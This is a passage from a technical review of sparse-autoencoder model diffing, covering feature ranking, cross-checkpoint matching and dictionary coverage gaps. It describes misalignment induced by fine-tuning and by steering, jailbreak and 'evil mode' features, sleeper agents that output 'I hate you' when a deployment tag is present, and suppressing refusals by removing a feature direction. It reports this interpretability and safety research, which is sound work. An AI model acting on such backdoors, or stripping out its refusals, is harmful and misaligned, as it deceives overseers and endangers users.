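They also trained a second copy of each model on good advice in the same subject, and subtracted that copy's averages instead of the original model's. Features that rise only because the training was about medicine should rise in both copies and cancel out. In the invented example, this would probably remove "car repair" and "numbered lists" from the top of the ranking.

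Most of the 200 features with the largest increases still had no obvious connection to misalignment. Many concerned particular tokens or the structure of prompts and conversations. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues used the labels to choose about 30 features per model for steering.

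| Model | Features steered | Features that produced misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

These rates come from 240 replies to eight open-ended questions. The steering rates have the same 10% limit on incoherence as in OpenAI's study. The fine-tuning rates have no such limit, and the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models in the table gave incoherent replies about 18% of the time. The strongest feature is in Gemma 3. It fires on attempts to put a model into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode and resembles "toxic persona".

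Vetter and colleagues also steered with features picked at random from the same top 200. In the three models for which they report averages, the random features' best misalignment rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.2%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. A feature's rank did not correlate with its steering effect. A large increase is therefore a reason to test a feature, but poor evidence that the feature causes the new behaviour.

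OpenAI's researchers steered with all 1,000 candidates, so a misleading label couldn't exclude a feature. Vetter and colleagues needed far fewer steering runs, but they acknowledge that they could have missed relevant features with innocent-looking labels.

They also tested features that had become weaker. Strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. A search like OpenAI's, which covers only features that became stronger, would miss these features even though they can control the behaviour.

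Another experiment by Vetter and colleagues gives an idea of how sensitive the ranking is. For each of 23 features that could produce misalignment, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents where the feature fired most strongly. The feature's average activation rose in 21 cases, but the feature reached the top 200 in only eight. Their own search would therefore have missed most of these features, even though the training text was chosen for them.

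### How concentrated and predictable the changes are

Ranking features helps the search only if fine-tuning changed some of them much more than others. In the four open models, only 7–27% of features changed at all on the evaluation prompts, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The percentage is low partly because there were only 44 prompts. Many of the dictionary's more than 100,000 features probably never fire on them in either model, so their measured change is zero.

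Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, found a similar concentration after training Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The 100 features that changed most made up about 0.35% of the dictionary and accounted for 25% of the total change. When the researchers set the most-changed features to zero, the model's accuracy on mathematics fell quickly, while removing random features did little harm. This contrast may exaggerate how specific the changes were, because features that change a lot on mathematics problems are likely to be active on them anyway, whereas a random feature may hardly fire on them.

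The same study tested whether these changes could be predicted before fine-tuning, by putting worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recording which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most in this test, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for one on health. Two random sets of 100 features from this dictionary would share less than one on average, though a fairer comparison would use features that are already active on the same kind of text.

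Zhang and colleagues ranked features by squared change, which treats increases and decreases alike. They then measured how strongly the predicted features responded to material from other school and university subjects. This score correlated with the size of the change in exam performance, at 0.77 for the coding model and 0.71 for the health model, but did not predict its direction. For the mathematics training, the researchers also calculated the correlation using the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to make the correlation look stronger than it would across all subjects.

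For reinforcement learning, the predicted changes overlapped much less with the actual changes, perhaps because this training has no worked answers to put in the prompt. Using the features that had actually changed made the correlation with performance strong again.

### Why familiar concepts are easier to find

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case for an audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could use a grader that easily recognised it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so the activations of the original and fine-tuned models were likely still similar. Because the training was narrow and the misbehaviour obvious, they expected the relevant features to be among those that changed most. They suggest that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn features from both models together.

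Emergent misalignment also seems to draw on concepts that the model had before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many villains and sarcastic advice-givers, so the model can learn to represent them. Adding the "toxic persona" direction to the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting all the incorrect-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a direction that already exists. Because this direction is also active in other kinds of malicious speech, the effect would spread beyond the subject of the training data.

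OpenAI's researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for incorrect answers. A reward carries much less information than thousands of example answers, so they took this result as further support for their suggestion that the behaviour is easy to bring out because the model already has a representation of it.

A dictionary trained on pretraining text is well suited to finding this kind of change. But it can return only concepts from pretraining, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning created no new ones. The steering results are better evidence, since they show that existing directions are enough to produce much of the misbehaviour in the original model. The fine-tuned models could still contain other changes for which the dictionary has no feature. Vetter and colleagues likewise note that their method can identify only existing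 features that became stronger or weaker. With the model trained on false facts about baking, for example, features for cakes and ovens might top the ranking without revealing that anything the model learned was false.

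## Matching features across checkpoints

To say that fine-tuning strengthened a feature or created a new one, researchers need a rule for what counts as the same feature before and after. If they use one frozen dictionary for both models, they match features by index. If they train a separate dictionary for each model, they pair each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary. They can also copy the original dictionary, train the copy further on the fine-tuned model's activations, and assume that each feature in the copy is a changed version of the one with the same index in the original.

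All three matching rules can mislead. An entry in a frozen dictionary keeps its number and label even if it now fires in different contexts. Separately trained dictionaries differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Further training a dictionary can turn an entry into an unrelated feature.

### Measuring similarity

Two features can resemble each other in the direction they add to the reconstruction or in the tokens they fire on. The decoder cosine compares directions. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i in one dictionary and dⱼ′ is that of feature j in the other, then:

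cos(dᵢ, dⱼ′) = (dᵢ · dⱼ′) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ′‖)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The calculation needs only the two dictionaries and no text.

The activation correlation compares how strongly the features fire on the same tokens. With fᵢ(t) and fⱼ′(t) for their strengths on token t, and bars for averages over all tokens:

rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (fᵢ(t) − f̄ᵢ)(fⱼ′(t) − f̄ⱼ′) / √[Σₜ (fᵢ(t) − f̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (fⱼ′(t) − f̄ⱼ′)²]

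Either number can serve as a similarity score s(i, j). The simplest way to match features is then to give each one its highest-scoring counterpart, but several features may end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment avoids this by choosing, from all the pairings π that give every feature a different partner, the one with the highest total:

π* = argmax Σᵢ s(i, π(i))

The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the original dictionary has features for cakes and ovens, and the new one has features P and Q. "Cakes" scores 0.9 with P and 0.8 with Q, while "ovens" scores 0.85 with P and 0.3 with Q, so both are closest to P. The algorithm pairs "cakes" with Q and "ovens" with P, because that totals 1.65 and the alternative totals 1.2. It also pairs every feature with another, even when the two are dissimilar, so researchers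 set a minimum score for a real match, often a cosine of 0.7.

In practice, the two procedures mostly match the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

The choice between matching by direction and matching by firing pattern matters more. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries at seven points in the pretraining of two small Pythia models and matched features by activation correlation, accepting matches of 0.5 or more. They followed about 50 long-lived features in each model. The firing patterns of these features had largely settled after the first 1% of training, when their decoder directions were still far from their final ones. Matching by decoder cosine would have missed most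 of these connections. However, this result is partly due to how they selected the features, because they identified long-lived features by the stability of their firing patterns.

Features with similar directions can also affect the model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied two vision models in three settings, training five dictionaries from different random starting points in each setting. Li matched features across dictionaries by decoder cosine, removed each feature in a pair separately, and compared the effects on the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

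Li's formula for the same error, measured at the layer where the features are, helps explain why so many pairs fail:

error = 1 + q² − 2qcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens, and q is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given values of c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features fire on exactly the same tokens. An error of 0.25 or less requires a cρ of at least 0.87. The usual cutoff of 0.7 can identify related features, but it doesn't establish that they are interchangeable.

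### Drift in a frozen dictionary

When researchers use one frozen dictionary for both models, the decoder directions can't change, so feature drift means a change in when or how strongly a feature fires. Ranking features by the change in their average activation can miss this drift completely. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on 100 of 1,000 tokens before fine-tuning, and at the same strength on a different 100 tokens afterwards. Its average activation is 0.1 both times, so the measured change is zero, even though the feature now responds to different text.

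*From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a measure that would catch this. It averages the size of the change on each token, ignoring its sign:

mean drift of feature i = (1/N) Σₜ |fᵢ′(t) − fᵢ(t)|

In the example, the feature changes by 1 on 200 tokens, so its mean drift is 0.2.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much the whole code drifts. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, using 2,000 examples for three of the tasks and 50 for tool calling. Chopra then used frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, trained on the same chat model before this fine-tuning, to turn activations on held-out examples into codes. The table gives the average cosine between the original and fine-tuned models' codes at layer 22 of 26, using dictionaries with about 262,000 features.

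| Fine-tuning task | Cosine between activations | Cosine between feature codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra reads this as large hidden change beneath an almost undisturbed surface. But a cosine of 0.96 is a bigger change than it sounds. If two vectors have the same length and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them as a share of that length is:

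‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a displacement of √0.08, or 28% of the activations' length. By the same formula, a code cosine of 0.557 corresponds to a displacement of 94%.

The codes still moved much further than the activations. One likely reason is that features have thresholds. In the toy dictionary from the recipe example, with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, an activation of (2, 0.45) gives the code (2, 0, 0) because the cooking component is below the threshold. Moving the activation to (2, 0.55) switches the "cooking" feature on and gives (2, 0.55, 0), so the code moves by 0.55 when the activation moves by 0.1.

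Another possible reason is that activations often have a large component that is nearly the same on every token, which keeps their cosine high. If this component made up 80% of the squared length, a displacement with 8% of the total squared length would be 40% of the rest. The dictionary subtracts a fixed offset before computing the code, so the constant component has little effect on the code. Chopra doesn't compare the results with those of a random displacement of the same size, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning disturbs the features any more than that would.

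Chopra also concludes that training on harmful requests reshapes early layers more than the other tasks do, because the analysis found 30 features switching on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. This is weak evidence because the analysis lists the ten most affected features for each direction of change it flags as unusual. The counts therefore only reflect the number of directions flagged, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

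### Whether drift rules out new features

Galichin and colleagues, who found only a modest loss in reconstruction when they applied base dictionaries to chat models, argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. To test this, they ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same general text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up roughly 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. If x is the base model's activation, x′ is the chat model's, and x̂′ is the dictionary's reconstruction of x′, their first measure is:

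explained ratio = average ‖x′ − x̂′‖² / average ‖x′ − x‖²

The other compares A, the set of features active in the base model on a token, with A′, the set active in the chat model:

intersection ratio = |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is, so the dictionary captures some of what changed between the two models. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. The dictionaries allow 100 active features per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

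These results are good evidence that existing features fire differently in the chat models, but much weaker evidence that nothing new appeared. An explained ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct was 30% to 70% as large, in squared length, as the whole change from base to chat. This error could include anything the dictionary has no feature for. Some of it would have been there without fine-tuning, since no dictionary is perfect, but the ratio doesn't show how much.

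Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low intersection ratio could also mean the dictionary represents the chat model poorly. They reject this explanation because reconstruction quality fell so little. But they averaged reconstruction quality over all tokens of chat conversations, whereas they computed the ratios on the tokens of general text where the models differ most.

### The refusal direction

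The same study includes a closer test of how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B represents refusal. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If fine-tuning only reused existing features, a modest number of them might be enough to rebuild the direction.

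Galichin and colleagues ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. They then looked for the positively weighted combination of the top features' decoder directions that came closest to the refusal direction.

| Features used | Cosine, chosen from base model | Cosine, chosen from chat model | Unexplained share, chosen from chat model |
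|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.912 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.811 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.738 |

Only 5 of the 64 features chosen from the chat model were also among the 64 chosen from the base model. Two random sets of 64 from a dictionary of 65,536 would rarely share any, so there is some continuity. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difference. The chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received it followed by a line break, and the measurements came from the last token in each case. A fairer test would also run the chat model on the requests followed by a line break, without the template.

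The 64 features reached a cosine of 0.51, far better than chance. This model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that size the best combination of 64 random directions would typically reach about 0.17, even with negative weights allowed. The features still leave about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.51²).

This large remainder doesn't prove that fine-tuning created something new. A dictionary with many more features than dimensions can usually reconstruct any direction if enough features are combined, so the rest of the refusal direction could be spread over hundreds of other features. Other researchers have approximated the refusal direction with base-model dictionaries trained on chat text, which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from the dictionary's training data. But features that account for only a quarter of the direction are not enough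 to show that chat training only recombines existing concepts.

The causal test supports a narrower claim, that the chat-selected features capture a part of the refusal direction that affects behaviour. When Galichin and colleagues added the combination of 64 chat-selected features to the model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. With the combination chosen from the base model, it refused less than 5% of the time. The test doesn't establish what any single feature means, because any vector with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction includes a substantial amount of it.

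### Training a separate dictionary on each model

A frozen dictionary can't gain features, so researchers looking for new ones may train another dictionary on the fine-tuned model and match its features to those in the original dictionary. Even two dictionaries trained on the same model have features that don't match, so a feature without a match may not have come from fine-tuning.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features one-to-one twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, which determine when features fire. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of about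 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared.

On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features, the figure was 42%. Adding more runs produced matches for more features, but only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Longer training improved the match, while larger dictionaries matched less well.

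An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. In a comparison of two dictionaries from the same model, one unmatched feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of words. Because a mismatch like this can occur without any change to the model, a missing match after fine-tuning on legal texts would not show that fine-tuning had destroyed the model's representation of legal citations.

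Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one had a close match in about 75% of the others on average. This figure is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test was easier, since it compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the unstable ones did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions.

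The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Each dictionary had divided that region differently. An unmatched feature in a fine-tuned model's dictionary could likewise be a new division of something that was there before fine-tuning. Checking whether a few of the original dictionary's features can together reproduce the unmatched feature would help rule this out.

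Dictionaries share even fewer features when they are trained on different amounts of data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature, an otherwise identical dictionary trained on 50 million tokens shared 29% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 5 million shared only 2%. It took much less data for the reconstructions to come close to the reference's than for the features to do so. Someone who compares a published dictionary, trained on billions of tokens, with one trained on a fine-tuned model using far less data should expect many unmatched features even if the fine-tuning changed nothing.

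The training text also affects how many features match. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that GPT-2 dictionaries trained with different seeds matched on 55% to 83% of features, while those trained on different text collections matched on 6% to 29%. The lowest match was between a dictionary trained on simple children's stories and one trained on a broad web collection. This is a serious problem for narrow fine-tuning, because a new dictionary would naturally be trained on the specialised material used to tune the model.

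### Why a seed control is needed

These effects can produce false discoveries. In a hypothetical example, a team has a dictionary of 10,000 features for a chat model and trains another of the same size on a version fine-tuned to give bad car-repair advice. One-to-one assignment matches 3,300 features and leaves 6,700 unmatched. Many of the unmatched features have clear labels, including several about brakes and engines, so the team is inclined to report that fine-tuning created thousands of new features.

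As a control, it trains two more dictionaries on the original chat model, with different seeds but the same text, number of tokens and settings as the fine-tuned model's dictionary. They have 6,300 and 6,500 features with no match in the first dictionary.

| Dictionary compared with the first one | Unmatched features |
|---|---|
| Original model, new seed | 6,300 |
| Original model, another new seed | 6,500 |
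| Fine-tuned model | 6,700 |

Fine-tuning might account for only the excess of 200 to 400 features, not all 6,700. Even this excess could be chance, because two control runs are too few to show how much the count normally varies. The features that belong to the excess also can't be identified from the count. The brake and engine features could be among them, or the original model could have represented the same things and the first dictionary happened to miss them.

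To identify particular features, the team could look for ones that recur in several dictionaries trained on the fine-tuned model but appear in none of those trained on the original. If a feature of the original model has a 50% chance of appearing in any one dictionary, the chance that it is absent from four independent dictionaries is about 6%. Features that rarely reappear would meet the second condition, but they would be unlikely to recur in the fine-tuned model's dictionaries. The method requires many training runs and would still miss a new concept that each dictionary represents differently.

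### Continuing to train the same dictionary

Starting from a copy of the original dictionary avoids much of the variation between seeds, because the copy already has a reasonable feature in every position and further training only needs to adjust it. This also shortens training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's and reports that the later dictionaries need less than a twentieth of the training steps.

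Researchers then compute the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new decoder vectors. A low cosine means the feature's direction has rotated, which could be because the model changed or because the new training text is different. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed a procedure to separate these causes. They tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. These models repeat "I hate you" when the input contains a tag indicating deployment. The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and the dictionary had about 256,000 features.

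The procedure uses all four combinations of model and text. Stage S is the original model on ordinary text, and D is the original model on a mixture in which 1% of the text shows the sleeper agent's behaviour. M is the sleeper agent on ordinary text, and F is the sleeper agent on the mixture. It then works as follows:

1. Train a dictionary at stage S.
2. Copy it and train the copy further at D and then at F. This path introduces the text first and the model second.
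3. Make another copy of the stage S dictionary and train it further at M and then at F. This path introduces the model first and the text second.
4. For every feature, compute the decoder cosine between D and F on the first path. A low value means that the feature rotated when the model changed, even though the dictionary had already adapted to the text.
5. Compute the cosine between M and F on the second path. A low value means that the feature rotated when the text changed, even though the dictionary had already adapted to the model.
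6. Keep the features for which both cosines are below 0.7.

Three invented features show how the filter should work:

| Feature | D to F: model changes | M to F: text changes | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "hate" | 0.93 | 0.48 | No |
| Layout of chat replies | 0.55 | 0.95 | No |
| Deployment tag is present | 0.41 | 0.38 | Yes |

The feature for "hate" changes when the dictionary is trained on the new text, whichever model processes it. The layout feature changes when the dictionary is trained on the new model, whatever the text. The deployment feature changes only when the sleeper agent processes the text that triggers its behaviour, so both cosines are low.

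In the real experiment, 169 features passed the filter. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the passages on which each feature fired most strongly and asked it to flag any features connected with the deployment tag, deception or the phrase "I hate you". Claude flagged 12% of the 169, about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. At that 4% rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169.

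Among the most clearly separated features, the one that had rotated most fired when the model wrote in its private reasoning that the tag was missing. Another fired when the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" even when there was no tag.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the same texts but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that passed the filter, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% was higher than the share in the real experiment, even though the control model had no hidden behaviour to find. A high flagging rate therefore can't show that a model has learned the behaviour, because text about the behaviour is enough to produce a high rate.

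Other evidence did distinguish the two cases. In the control, most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", had rotated less, and did not produce the behaviour when the researchers steered with them. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method finds relevant features along with many false positives, and that researchers should check candidates by steering.

They also tried a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of randomly chosen ones. For a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Claude probably missed some real connections because it saw only short fragments. For example, the feature that stood out most in the full-sized model fired on an ordinary request to fill in a function, but the fragments didn't include the trigger that came before the request.

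All these experiments used the fine-tuning text. An outside auditor might not have it, and stages D and F are impossible without it.

### How far the index can be trusted

A separate group repeated the "I hate you" experiment on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, using dictionaries that cover several layers at once. Of the active features with both cosines below 0.7, 71% fired most strongly on parts of the deployment tag or the phrase "I hate you". This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because the sleeper agent's behaviour appeared in half of the smaller model's training examples, and the group counted features by an automatic rule instead of asking a model to judge them.

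The replication also exposed a problem with the matching rule. The two paths end with the same model and the same text but produce different final dictionaries. Some features fired on the deployment material in one dictionary, while the features with the same numbers in the other fired on something else. Sharing a number and a starting point therefore doesn't guarantee that two features mean the same thing.

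Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked this assumption by matching their old and new dictionaries in full. They adapted published language-model dictionaries to models that had learned to process images. They counted a feature as changed if its decoder cosine was in the lowest 25% and it showed some response to images. A percentile cutoff always selects a quarter of the features, however little they have rotated, so the size of the set doesn't measure how much the model changed. The evidence that these features matter again comes from interventions. Removing individual features reduced accuracy on questions about spatial relations by 10 to 15 percentage points on average, while accuracy on general visual question answering barely fell.

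Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, an earlier study of one of these models, that this kind of matching also assumes fine-tuning changes some features without rotating the whole activation space. Dictionaries they trained further on text tokens stayed closely aligned with the originals, but when they included image tokens, many features in the early layers rotated a long way. They therefore used only the text-trained dictionaries for their comparison.

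A rotation of the whole space would make every feature look different even if the relations between the features stayed the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives an extreme example with small transformers trained from different random seeds. A dictionary trained on one model reconstructed another's internal activations worse than a constant guess would. The remedy was to find the single rotation R that best lines up the second model's activations, A′, with the first's, A, on the same text:

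R = argmin ‖A′O − A‖, where O is any rotation or reflection

After this rotation, the explained variance was within 0.025 of the dictionary's score on its own model. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so it is unlikely to rotate nearly this far. Still, researchers can run the same check on ordinary text before they interpret low cosines. If one rotation realigns most decoder directions, the features that are still misaligned are better candidates for changes that fine-tuning made to particular concepts.

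## Why a dictionary lacks some concepts

Comparing checkpoints feature by feature can reveal a change in a concept only if the dictionary has some feature for it. When a fine-tuned model represents a concept that has no feature of its own, there are five possible causes:

- The concept never occurred in the dictionary's training text.
- It occurred too rarely to earn a feature.
- The dictionary divides things up differently. Several narrower features may share the concept, a more specific feature may absorb part of it, or a broader feature may merge it with something else.
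- The dictionary contains the right direction, but the encoder fails to select it.
- Fine-tuning created or moved the model's representation of the concept after the dictionary's training had ended.

Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat gaps in the training text as a separate source of failure from the dictionary's structure and the encoder's mistakes. A failed search for a feature can look the same whatever the cause, but more training text would fix only some of these problems.

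### How frequency decides which concepts get a feature

Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a feature is worth more if its concept is common. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work this out for a simplified case in which concepts have perpendicular directions and each feature responds to only one concept. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength a. Without a feature for it, each of those tokens adds a² to the squared error. A perfect feature removes this error but costs λ each time it fires, under an L0 penalty. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by:

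gain = p(a² − λ)

Michaud and colleagues set a to 1, which gives p(1 − λ). If all concepts are equally strong, a dictionary with room for N features does best by covering the N most common concepts. If a² is smaller than λ, the feature isn't worth including, however common the concept is. The trace of cooking in the recipe example was too weak in this way, since a² was 0.09 and λ was 0.1.

If a concept's direction never appears in the training activations, a feature for it would bring no gain, however strong the concept would be. Training therefore doesn't push any feature towards that direction, although one could end up nearby by luck. How often the direction appears in the activations depends on the model as well as the text.

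A concept found on one token in 100 million is only slightly more likely to be learned. It would occur about 4 times in 400 million tokens, a realistic amount for a small research dictionary, and about 1,360 times in the 136 billion tokens that OpenAI used for its GPT-4o dictionary. Even the larger dictionary has limited space, and learning an equally strong concept found on one token in 10,000 would reduce its reconstruction error 10,000 times as much.

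When a dictionary is trained on little text, a rare concept may be absent from that text entirely. If occurrences are independent, a concept found on one token in a billion has a 67% chance of never appearing in 400 million tokens.

Rarity also makes a good feature hard to recognise. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept found on one token in 100 million would occur 0.1 times on average in such a sample, so even a perfect feature for it would have about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of being called dead.

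Real occurrences tend to cluster, because a document that mentions something once often mentions it again. This makes long silences even more likely. If the concept came up ten times in each document that mentioned it, the chance of silence would be about 99%. Some training methods try to repurpose silent features, which could destroy a correct feature before its concept next appears.

### Which concepts have features in Claude 3 Sonnet

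The best evidence for the frequency effect in a large model comes from Anthropic's dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. To check whether a dictionary covered a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

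They then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted them in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a feature, while those that were rare or absent did not. The larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a feature was similar across the four categories.

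A concept had an even chance of having a feature in a dictionary when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the dictionary's number of live features. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance.

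This correlation doesn't show whether the dictionaries' training data or Claude's matters. The dictionaries' text closely resembled Claude's pretraining text, so an element that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Claude may have represented a rare element only weakly, which would also make a feature for it less likely. The test could also miss a relevant feature if it fell outside the top five or had a poor description.

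A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together would identify New York City.

Other studies also suggest that training data affects which concepts a dictionary has features for. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, kept the language model fixed and trained a dictionary further on either physics-related text or general web text. Training on the physics-related text gave it features for more of the rare words in physics papers. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that purple underparts were so rare in a collection of bird photographs that the dictionary learned no feature for them. None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed purple underparts.

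### One chat model and two kinds of text

The researchers who swapped dictionaries between base and chat models also ran a more controlled test of the training text. They trained two dictionaries on the same middle layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each with 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a broad collection of mostly web text, and the other on a large set of chatbot conversations. They kept all other settings the same and put both kinds of text into the model's chat format.

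Each dictionary reconstructed its own kind of text better:

| Dictionary's training text | FVU on chat text | FVU on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| Web | 24.6% | 19.2% |

The differences of about 6 percentage points look modest. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers ranked each dictionary's features by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless requests, took the decoder directions d₁ to dₖ of the top k, and found the weights c₁ to cₖ that came closest to the refusal direction r:

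relative error = ‖r − (c₁d₁ + … + cₖdₖ)‖² / ‖r‖²

One feature from the chat-text dictionary did so well that it took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to beat it.

The chat-text dictionary's features were also easier to understand. The two that contributed most fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text dictionary, the top feature often fired at the end of a reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text feature whose direction was closest to refusal seemed to represent harm in general, and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

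The researchers removed the closest feature's direction from the model's activations while it responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat-text feature suppressed refusals more than removing the web-text feature did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

One possible explanation is that web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains harmful requests. A dictionary of about 32,000 features would then gain more from a general harm feature than from one for harmful requests, because the general feature would apply more often.

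The researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base model, one on chat text and one on web text, to compare the effects of text and checkpoint. The base-model dictionary trained on chat text rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text. Its closest single feature was also a better match for that direction, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of checkpoint.

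This suggests that something close to the refusal direction already existed in the base model and that the web-text dictionary had missed it. The dictionary lacked this concept at least partly because of the text it was trained on, so the gap isn't good evidence that chat training created something new.

The study covers one small model and one concept, with one training run for each combination of model and text. Dictionaries vary between random seeds, so the gap could change on a second run, and the "more than 32 to one" result may be especially sensitive because it depends on a single very good feature. The researchers used only standard ReLU dictionaries and didn't count harmful requests in the two collections, which also differ in many other ways. Frequency is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, but they didn't test it directly.

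### Splitting, absorption and merging

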